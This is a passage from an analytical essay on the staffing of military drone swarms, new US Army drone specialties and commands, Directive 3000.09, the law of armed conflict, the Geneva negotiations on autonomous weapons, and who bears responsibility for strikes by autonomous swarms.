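Evaluators in the competition consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and works with different vehicles. But maintainers need spare parts and knowledge for every type of vehicle in a mixed fleet, so a product that reduces the operator's workload could still increase the unit's total workload.

### Six people for a small drone, two for a Reaper

A small drone can need up to six people, including those who maintain it. The Air Force lists a basic crew of two for the much larger Reaper, but that figure leaves out the mechanics and the take-off and landing team, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

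Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, has used a far higher number. According to iHLS's *Robotic Battlefield*, he said the goal was to go from 50 soldiers supporting one drone or robot to one human supporting 50 robots. That would reduce the staff per robot by a factor of 2,500. Tseng's company sells autonomy software, and iHLS does not explain which jobs the 50 soldiers do. The OFFSET commanders each directed more than 50 robots, but with a supporting team.

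Suppose a unit has ten small drones, each with its own pilot and a ground crew of five who launch, recover and repair it. The unit has 60 people. If one supervisor replaces the ten pilots and nothing else changes, 51 people remain. Operators per drone fall by 90 per cent, from 1 to 0.1, but people per drone fall by only 15 per cent, from 6 to 5.1.

The unit can save more by sharing its ground crews. If each drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs its crew for 10 minutes, the crew can look after other drones while it flies. The fan-out formula also applies here and gives 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 drones per crew. Three crews, or 15 people, can therefore serve all ten drones.

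| Arrangement | Pilots or supervisors | Ground crew | Total | People per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pilots, ten ground crews | 10 | 50 | 60 | 6 |
| One supervisor, ten ground crews | 1 | 50 | 51 | 5.1 |
| Ten pilots, three shared ground crews | 10 | 15 | 25 | 2.5 |
| One supervisor, three shared ground crews | 1 | 15 | 16 | 1.6 |

Sharing the ground crews saves 35 people, while replacing the pilots saves nine. The unit could share its crews even without a swarm.

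But sharing works only if the drones need their crews at different times. If all ten land together after an attack, three crews need 40 minutes to get them ready again. If each drone leaves as soon as it is ready, the first three are due back just as the tenth takes off. The unit can prepare for one mass attack in advance, but it needs more people on the ground to repeat the attack quickly. Mass attacks are one of the main reasons for having a swarm, so planners should be careful with staffing figures from operations in which drones take off one after another.

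A total of 16 is also a little low. If one of ten pilots falls ill, the unit can still fly nine drones, but if its only supervisor falls ill, it may not be able to fly any, so it needs a second supervisor. Each pilot also watched a camera, so without them the unit may want an analyst. It would probably also want a specialist for the software and radio network. These three additions bring the total to 19 people, or 1.9 per drone.

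With 100 drones, the same unit would need 25 ground crews of five (125 people) and ten supervisors, each handling ten drones. If better software let each supervisor handle 20 drones, the unit would need five fewer people. If better launching equipment let each ground crew work with four people, it would need 25 fewer. The Straits Times reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, counts automatic take-off and landing among its next challenges. For an army short of soldiers, automating those steps could be more useful than raising the number of drones per supervisor.

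Nobody has to recover or repair a one-way attack drone that has hit its target, but somebody has to deliver, assemble and arm a new one for every flight. Some of the maintainers' work moves to the supply units, so a count of people at the launch site would leave out the people who do it.

### One soldier to fly and repair

The U.S. Army is merging its separate jobs for tactical drone operators (specialty 15W) and repairers (15E) into one, the tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist (15X). Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that the Army wanted existing operators and repairers to requalify by October 2026. New recruits, who make up about two-thirds of the first wave, take a 15-week course in Arizona on assembling, repairing and flying drones of several sizes.

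By the end of August 2026, more than 250 soldiers had graduated from the course. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs it, expected to have trained 770 by the end of the year. If he meant the calendar year, the school had to train about twice as many people in the remaining four months as it had so far. The Army plans to have 2,000 to 3,000 of these specialists, though Gourgues says the number may change. He has enough recruits but is running out of barracks beds for them.

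Merging the operator and repairer jobs makes sense for swarms. Suppose a unit has five operators and five repairers, and new software lets one person direct all its drones. Four operators then have little to do while the repairers fix damaged drones. If all ten soldiers can do both jobs, nine can help with repairs. The unit can then get its drones back in the air sooner or manage with fewer people.

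The drawback is that soldiers have to learn two jobs in 15 weeks, on equipment that keeps changing. Gourgues wants them each to be a "jack of all trades" who can learn a new device within hours. He compares the task to teaching someone 30 weapons instead of one rifle. His instructors change the material for every class and argue about what belongs in it. When drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable appeared, the instructors could buy one and show it to students within a week or two. Training updated this quickly will probably be useful, but graduates may know less than the specialists they replace when a repair is difficult.

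The course prepares soldiers for more than swarms. It gives priority to the largest drones that 15X soldiers use, which share airspace with jets and helicopters, so students have to learn about weather, air traffic control and flight rules. Soldiers outside the specialty can fly the smaller drones, but Gourgues thinks a 15X stands out by being able to tell a commander how best to use them, which is closer to planning than to piloting.

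Nieberg mentions no training in supervising several drones at once. If Auterion's claim of two-hour training is accurate, such training can be short, but two hours is hardly enough to practise spotting a wrong target or a drone in trouble.

The Army has also changed its physical requirements as drone work shifts from flight crews toward soldiers on the ground. Drone operators and repairers used to need a flight physical. 15Xs need a basic airborne physical and must meet demanding strength and fitness standards, because many of them will move with infantry and armoured units.

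The Army has created a job above the 15X for warrant officers, the robotics technician, or 390A. Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. In *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks autonomy on the battlefield requires more than drone pilots and mechanics.

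### The Army's order of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to add 15X and 390A posts to all units where they apply, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). He also told Army staff to work out how autonomous systems would fit into at least six kinds of existing unit: aviation, armour, artillery and missiles, supply, engineers and training. The Army is supposed to have several types of autonomous system in service by fiscal year 2028.

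Telle's memo also creates a headquarters, the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* reports that the Army is converting an existing command into it and that a three-star general will lead it. One of the new command's first tasks is to prepare trials in the Army's largest formations. I Corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats, III Corps an armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps a company that clears obstacles. XVIII Airborne Corps will test companies for aerial reconnaissance and transport.

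In another experiment, the Eighth Army will let helicopter pilots control drones' sensors directly. These pilots are already flying an aircraft, so the drone adds to their work instead of replacing a pilot. The trials could provide the staffing figures that advertisements for swarms leave out, if the Army counts everyone who keeps an autonomous company running and compares the total with the number in an ordinary company.

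### A command for autonomous warfare

The Army's plans are part of a larger reorganisation. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces supplied by the Army, Navy and other services. Most such commands cover a region, but this one would cover a type of warfare, as U.S. Cyber Command does. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare for the command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

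*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo set the next deadlines. Project Agincourt was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December. The Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wanted the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

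Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing. According to the National Law Review, this largely mirrors Project Agincourt but gives the command less power over buying equipment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the command would also be responsible for joint training, doctrine and supplying forces.

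It is slightly unclear whether the Senate's proposal would require the command or only allow it. The Arms Control Association describes a mandate to create it, while the Senate Armed Services Committee uses the word "permitting" in its own summary.

Much of the reorganisation was still a plan in early December 2026, as the table shows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| 15X specialty | In force, with soldiers graduating |
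| 390A specialty | In force |
| More 15X and 390A posts in Army units | Ordered on 1 October 2026 |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Ordered, with an existing command chosen for conversion |
| Trials of autonomous units | Planned |
| Project Agincourt | At work |
| Pentagon direction on robotics career fields | Due on 4 December 2026 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed for 1 October 2027 |
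| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Proposed in a Senate bill |

Sources disagree on whether the Pentagon needs Congress to approve a new combatant command. Vincent writes that the command must be authorised by law. According to the National Law Review, an existing law lets the president create one if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more convincing because it cites the law and a recent precedent. But the planned command is also supposed to have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment, and Military Times reports that these powers require an act of Congress. The president could therefore probably create the headquarters alone, but it might depend on the armed services for people and money.

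The Senate's version was also far from becoming law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its bill by 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The law firm lists the robotic command among the differences negotiators still had to resolve. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Congress must start again under Democratic committee leaders. The Senate also has to confirm the new commander, and on the Pentagon's timetable the new Senate would probably hold that vote.

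Some people who support more drones oppose a separate command for them. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that engineers should develop drones together with the crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles that will work alongside them. It quotes the retired general David Deptula, who expects a separate command to complicate targeting, communications and supply. The association advocates for the Air Force, which could lose influence to the new command. Its argument is still reasonable for staffing swarms, since an infantry unit's launch crew has to move, hide and eat with that unit.

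A separate command could be better at setting one training standard for supervisors, so that a soldier who moves from an Army swarm to a Marine one does not have to start again. It could also be better at protecting the careers of supervisors who are neither pilots nor infantry soldiers. The two approaches are compatible if the command sets standards while the specialists serve in ordinary units. Telle's order already spreads specialists across the Army, but it does not specify how his new headquarters would fit under Hegseth's.

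### Ukraine's drone units

Ukraine put drone crews into its fighting units before it set up a separate branch for them, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. A branch recruits and trains its own people, while the planned American command would mostly direct people the services supply. Ukraine also has drone crews outside that branch. The operator who praised Pasika, for example, belongs to the National Guard's 11th Brigade.

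The shortage of people has influenced swarms more directly in Ukraine than in the United States, as the five-bomber raids of Lasar's Group show. The Straits Times reports that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms in February 2025, and some of their systems reached combat that year. The Ukrainians have mostly bought software for existing crews to use, while the Americans are rewriting job descriptions before they have many swarms to staff.

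According to Russian military commentators, Ukraine attacked a narrow stretch of front with 300 to 400 drones in March 2026. The Straits Times suggested that swarms may have played a role. If every drone had needed its own team of six, the attack would have taken 1,800 to 2,400 people. At 1.6 people per drone, as in the example with shared ground crews, it would have taken 480 to 640. The true number depends on how many drones each crew launched and over how many hours, which the commentators did not say.

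### Strain on supervisors and ground crews

Merging jobs can reduce the number of soldiers needed, but it can also wear out those who do the combined work. Small Wars Journal (2026) raises this concern about a planned merger of specialties in the Army's air defence units. It urges the Army to reduce the risk of burnout and offer incentives that attract and keep soldiers, and it suggests 15X as a current case to learn from. A soldier who supervises drones by day and repairs them by night could fall behind in either job. But the merger might also reduce strain, because more people can take over when someone needs rest.

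Killing is another source of distress. Moral injury is lasting distress after someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A crew that flies one armed drone may watch the same person for hours, choose him as a target and see him die in close-up. Rates of stress and moral injury among such crews can't be assumed to apply to a swarm's supervisor, who may spend a few seconds on each target or never see some of them.

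Supervising a swarm could be easier or harder than piloting a single drone. Supervisors may see fewer disturbing images because they spend less time watching each target. But if one supervisor replaces ten pilots, that person may take part in ten times as many strikes. A supervisor with only a veto may also feel guilty about a wrong strike that went ahead unreviewed, even though software chose the target. This might be worse than having had no say, especially if there was never enough time to use the veto.

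A ground crew loader whose tablet shows no target may learn what the drones hit only later, or never. Not knowing could protect the loader from distress, or it could lead the loader to imagine the worst.

These are only reasons to expect different rates. To measure the rates, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and record how many strikes they approved, how many they could not review and what they saw afterwards. They would also need a comparison group of pilots who work similar hours, because night shifts and lack of sleep can make people ill on their own.

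## What the rules require of the human

The officer who sends twelve drones to search a road near a village must follow both their own armed forces' policy on weapons that select targets and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which applies to every side in a war. For an American officer, neither requires a person to approve every strike. People must still make certain judgements about the use of force, but they can make many of them before launch.

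### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule includes commanders, an officer who chooses the stretch of road, the time limit and the permitted type of target is exercising judgement, even if nobody looks at the vehicles the drones later find.

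The directive also sets out how the armed forces can get an autonomous weapon approved. That procedure would have no use if a person had to approve every strike, because no weapon would then count as autonomous. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments, directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

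The rules do not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor with a veto. But the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which also apply to these weapons, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour. A drone without a radio link could meet this only by detecting its own errors and shutting itself down. That might work for a navigation fault, but the drone would not detect the error if its software had labelled a tractor as a tank with high confidence.

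A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A target can be an individual vehicle or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. The table applies these definitions to different orders for a swarm.

| Order to the swarm | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the vehicles the supervisor selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
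| Attack four particular tanks in a column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any armoured vehicle on the road unless the supervisor objects | Autonomous | Yes |
| Attack any armoured vehicle on the road, with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down drones attacking a staffed base unless the supervisor objects | Autonomous | No |

The last order is exempt because the supervised weapon defends people against a sudden or massed attack and fires only at objects. A weapon that has both modes needs the review, so senior officials have to approve a swarm whose drones normally wait for the supervisor's choice but can search for targets by themselves after losing contact. The swarm doesn't need that approval if drones that lose contact can only carry on to a target the supervisor has already selected.

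The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the area and time the commander intended, and that if it can't, it stops or prompts the operator for more input. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the surroundings requires a new review. A swarm approved to hunt tanks in open desert would probably need one before it searched a town. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

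Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a particular risk with swarms. The armed services must also train and certify operators. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an officer readied the Patriot launchers and one fired.

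None of this settles how much judgement is "appropriate". Verbruggen contrasts two American air defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. With Aegis, which protects warships, commanders write rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Patriot crews choose between pre-programmed modes, so designers and testers make more of the decisions. Both systems leave a role for human judgement, and an official could defend either as appropriate. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

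It is also unclear which software the rules cover, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a program that ranks targets for a swarm could be exempt from the senior review if a person formally selects each target, even if that person nearly always picks the first on the list.

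### An update due on 3 September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. He gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The update had not been released by 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed the lack of agreement on what an "autonomous weapon" is in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December. Vincent does not mention one in her report on the deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, although that command would presumably have to follow it.

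The 2023 version is therefore probably still in force, though the Pentagon sometimes changes its rules quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update might demand of a supervisor. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it "as needed". A strict reading would make it hard to justify drones that nobody can contact. But Trump also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the text does not mention approval of individual strikes. The Pentagon could probably keep, tighten or loosen the present wording without contradicting the memorandum.

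### AI that initiates actions

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its official procedure for choosing what to attack, has a new chapter on the future. The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it for an article carried by NDTV. The chapter says that in today's systems, a human in the loop initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

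A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

The two statements are compatible as descriptions of the present, since the doctrine also describes a human as currently in the loop. They conflict if "always" is a promise about the future. If AI starts an attack while a person only monitors it, that person is on the loop. In a completely autonomous system, nobody is in the loop or on it.

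The official could avoid the conflict by counting only the decision to launch as "critical". A human would then be in the loop for the launch, but the drones would choose their targets and attack unless someone objected. This reading would make the statement true but much less reassuring. The Pentagon has not explained which decisions it considers critical.

The statement is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets the Pentagon approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The statement may be accurate for the department's current AI programs but not cover every automated weapon. Patriot batteries, for example, could fire in automatic mode in 2003.

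The doctrine does not authorise any particular swarm, because a new autonomous weapon would still need the senior review or a waiver. It warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It suggests where American planners expect to go, but is weak evidence that commanders are already letting AI start attacks.

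### Launching a swarm under the law of war

Humanitarian law imposes three main duties on people who plan and carry out attacks. The fullest statement is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding. Directive 3000.09 also requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the law of war.

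Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. The officer with the twelve drones can limit them to armoured vehicles, but also needs good reason to believe that the software can tell those from farm vehicles on this road, in this light. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The duty also protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight or are surrendering, such as a crew climbing out of a tank.

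Even a low error rate per target can give a swarm a high chance of at least one mistake. If one in 20 proposed targets is wrong and the mistakes are independent, twelve attacks have about a 46 per cent chance of including at least one wrong target. Errors do not automatically make an attack unlawful, since human pilots also make them. But an officer who knows the error rate has to take it into account before launch, for example by choosing a road with little civilian traffic.

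Under the rule of proportionality, the officer must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Stopping tanks that are about to overrun a position may justify a risk to bystanders that destroying one empty transporter would not. Software can estimate how many people are within range of an explosion, but the value of destroying a vehicle depends on what else is happening in the battle.

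During a swarm attack, both the military advantage of hitting a target and the expected harm to civilians can change. If the first six drones stop a column of vehicles, destroying a seventh vehicle may achieve little, while villagers may have come out to help the wounded. An officer who compared harm and advantage only at launch would be relying on an outdated assessment.

The third duty is to take precautions. The attacker must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

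This last requirement raises the question of whether a drone needs a working link. The law does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone flying at 20 metres per second for 40 minutes covers 48 kilometres. Far more can change in that time, so an officer who sends drones without a link needs tighter limits on area and time. If the order is to destroy anything in an area, as it was near Bakhmut, the officer would need good reason to expect only enemy forces there for the whole search.

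What is "feasible" also depends on choices the army made earlier. In the veto example, eight of the twelve targets went unreviewed. A commander could correctly argue that one supervisor could not feasibly have reviewed them in that minute, but the army decided how many supervisors to assign. A lawyer judging the attack should also look at the staffing plan.

Governments also have to consider these problems before they deploy a swarm. Verbruggen points out that international law requires a legal review of new weapons while they are still under study or development. She also warns that operators can formally decide to strike without being meaningfully involved in the decision, which could lead to violations of the law.

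### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), who wants binding rules, calls the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He compares it to what happened at the November conference, where Russia and the United States weakened the text phrase by phrase. He gives no details of what the September report requires of operators, so his description does not show how much human control it protects.

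Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the November conference to open negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The supporters wanted a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028.

According to Løvold, they gave up most of this during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the latter phrase, although the convention's full title also refers to prohibitions or restrictions on weapons. By half past three, the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

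The states agreed to spend two years working out an instrument by consensus. The expert group can also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews. The states may therefore end up with a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. The decision does not yet change anything for soldiers who supervise swarms.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because the states now have a mandate and a binding instrument is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the states that objected to binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

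### British, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian policy

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The British position is therefore close to the American one, and a swarm could satisfy it without a supervisor approving each strike.

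China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks. It listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns on its own in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover very little. It would not cover a swarm whose operator has a veto, because someone can stop it, or a drone with no link to an operator, if its software doesn't learn during use.

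Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Its objections in November fit this policy, under which a Russian commander could require human approval for strikes, keep a veto over them, or only set limits before launch. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia probably had only limits set before launch.

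Ukraine's declared policy of not using weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement is stricter than the other three. If the accounts of the tests in Crimea and near Bakhmut are accurate, Ukraine has gone beyond what that policy allows.

### The case for a treaty

The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. This would give soldiers a clearer rule than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The officer could still let the drones search for armoured vehicles, within limits, but not for people. The ban would also cover the drones near Bakhmut if they attacked soldiers as Kokhanovskyy described.

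Banning only the targeting of people also covers the judgments that are hardest for software. A tank is recognizable even when it is not moving, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on a gesture or an injury. A common rule would also reassure a government that its restraint does not simply help an enemy that has promised nothing. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews.

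But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the opponents include two of the countries doing most to develop these weapons. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to look for a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence suppliers and allies if its members stayed in when they felt threatened.

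Checking compliance would be harder than with mines, because a software change that nobody can see from outside could let a drone attack without waiting for a supervisor's approval. Inspectors would need access to the software or to records of each attack. A treaty could require states to keep such records, but an army at war is unlikely to show them to its enemy.

### The case for existing law

American officials prefer existing law with detailed national guidance. Humanitarian law already covers every weapon, including future ones, so a slow treaty process need not leave a legal gap. Guidance can also be more practical than a treaty. Directive 3000.09 covers testing, training and screen design, and the government can revise it every year as the technology changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states do not yet agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon,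 and a treaty's definition might be out of date before enough states had ratified the treaty.

This approach depends on people following the guidance, and some evidence suggests they do not always do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

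The survey was small, included tools that are not weapons and concerned a 2021 memo, so it does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Six of the ten officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the systems, as careful teams should. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because the directive relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon needs new tests, and a swarm may meet conditions that no tester anticipated.

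A policy is also easier to change than a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer American rules in its defence bill for 2027, which would write the senior review into law and require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

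The Pentagon has resisted suppliers' limits on how it uses their AI models. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive said the technology was not yet reliable enough. The June memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system that soldiers depend on. Elected governments have a good claim to make these decisions instead of companies, but without suppliers' limits, the government's own rules matter more.

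### The case for more autonomy

Some planners think armies will have to relax even flexible rules, because jamming cuts the link to the supervisor and opponents are automating. An army whose drones wait for approval, or hold fire when they lose contact with the supervisor, may lose soldiers to an enemy whose drones do neither. That is a moral reason for autonomy as well as a military one.

This argument is most convincing when a base is under attack by dozens of drones or missiles. The defenders can't choose when the attack starts, and the targets are machines. Directive 3000.09 already makes an exception for that situation. An officer sending a swarm to hunt vehicles usually has more choice about when and where to attack, and so may not face the same urgency.

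A large number of targets does not by itself rule out human review. U.S. Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours. Seven people on duty around the clock could finish in a day, which would require 21 people in three shifts. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably spare that many, though they would fall behind if many targets appeared at once, and some decisions would need more than one person.

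Greater autonomy can also undermine the testing that is supposed to make it acceptable. Homeland Security News Wire describes weapons that would keep learning from new data after deployment. Testers could certify such a weapon in spring and find that it classified vehicles differently by summer, perhaps because an enemy had deliberately shown it misleading targets. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial software change requires a new senior review, which is hardly practical if the software changes during a battle. An army could avoid this problem by letting drones collect data in use but updating their software only after new tests.

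Jamming is a harder problem, because adding supervisors cannot restore a lost link. If the officer can neither approve targets before contact breaks nor find an area without civilians, the officer must either call off the attack or launch drones that will select their own targets. Soldiers may die if the attack is called off, but the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply when the link is down.

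## Who answers for what a swarm does

Suppose the officer decides to launch. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link to the twelve drones, but they keep searching the road for armoured vehicles, as the officer had set them to do. Twenty-five minutes later, one of them mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills nine passengers. Whether anyone is "responsible" depends on what the word means. A government can owe compensation for an attack even if no soldier committed a crime, and a soldier can be punished for an attack that harmed nobody.

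### From the government to the supervisor

The table separates five forms of responsibility.

| Form | What it requires | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Someone acting for the state breaks one of its international obligations | The state |
| Criminal liability | A war crime, committed with the state of mind the law demands | Supervisors, planners, commanders and, in rare cases, developers |
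| Command responsibility | A superior fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Commanders and civilian superiors |
| Military discipline | A breach of orders or duty | Members of the armed forces |
| Moral blame | Some knowledge of the danger and some control over it | Anyone, including ministers and company managers |

State responsibility covers the most cases. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that nobody has to prove a particular soldier was at fault, unless the rule the state broke requires fault. The breach can also happen long before the attack, since a government that never trained its soldiers in the law of war might already have broken a duty that applies in peacetime. But a state can't be imprisoned, and the passengers' families would probably need a government to take up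 their claim.

A criminal court looks at what each person did, knew and intended. It could convict a supervisor who approved the bus as a target knowing what it was, or a planner who put it on the target list. Developers are harder to convict because they may write the software years before anyone uses it, and Bo and colleagues find it unclear when a developer's work would count as taking part in a later crime.

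Command responsibility covers only a commander's failures to act. A commander who orders a crime is liable for giving the order. Schmitt (2013), a specialist in the law of war, gives the example of a subordinate who programs a weapon to commit war crimes. The commander answers for this if he or she knew or should have known and did nothing, or found out later and held nobody to account. Command responsibility requires a crime by a human subordinate, since a drone can't commit one, so it doesn't apply if the bus was an honest mistake by everyone involved.

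The military can discipline a soldier when no war crime has occurred. A supervisor who left the console could be punished for dereliction of duty even if the drones hit only tanks. This makes discipline the easiest form of accountability to use against a soldier. But it doesn't apply to the company that wrote the software, and the superiors who decide whom to punish may themselves have chosen the staffing or the lost-contact setting.

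### Three drones look at one vehicle

Any of these forms is harder to apply when several drones contribute to one attack. Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three ways of combining the drones' readings. Suppose three drones look at the same vehicle, and their software puts the probability that it is armoured at 90, 80 and 60 per cent. The designers have set a threshold of 70 per cent.

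If every drone must reach the 70 per cent threshold, the swarm does not attack, because the third drone falls short. Oktenli writes that small Ukrainian drone teams worked much like this early in the war, and that responsibility was fairly easy to trace because people's confirmations were explicit and recorded. That applies when a person confirms each reading. If the third drone had reported 75 per cent, however, all three could have passed the threshold without anyone looking at the vehicle. Investigators would then have to find out who chose 70 per cent, and who launched the drones knowing this rule.

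Under the second arrangement, an operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and the planners expect to lose many of the others. For the three readings, this would mean a majority vote, so the swarm would attack. An investigator could not explain the attack from any single drone's record. The people who chose the size of the majority and the commander who accepted it made the human decision, unless a supervisor also approved the strike.

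Finally, one drone can lead while the others follow. The swarm attacks if the first drone is the leader but not if the third is. According to Oktenli, analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. In principle, the decision is easy to trace, because one person set the leader's limits. But if the enemy deceives the leader, every follower makes the same mistake. An inquiry would then have to establish whether the person who set the limits understood what the followers would do.

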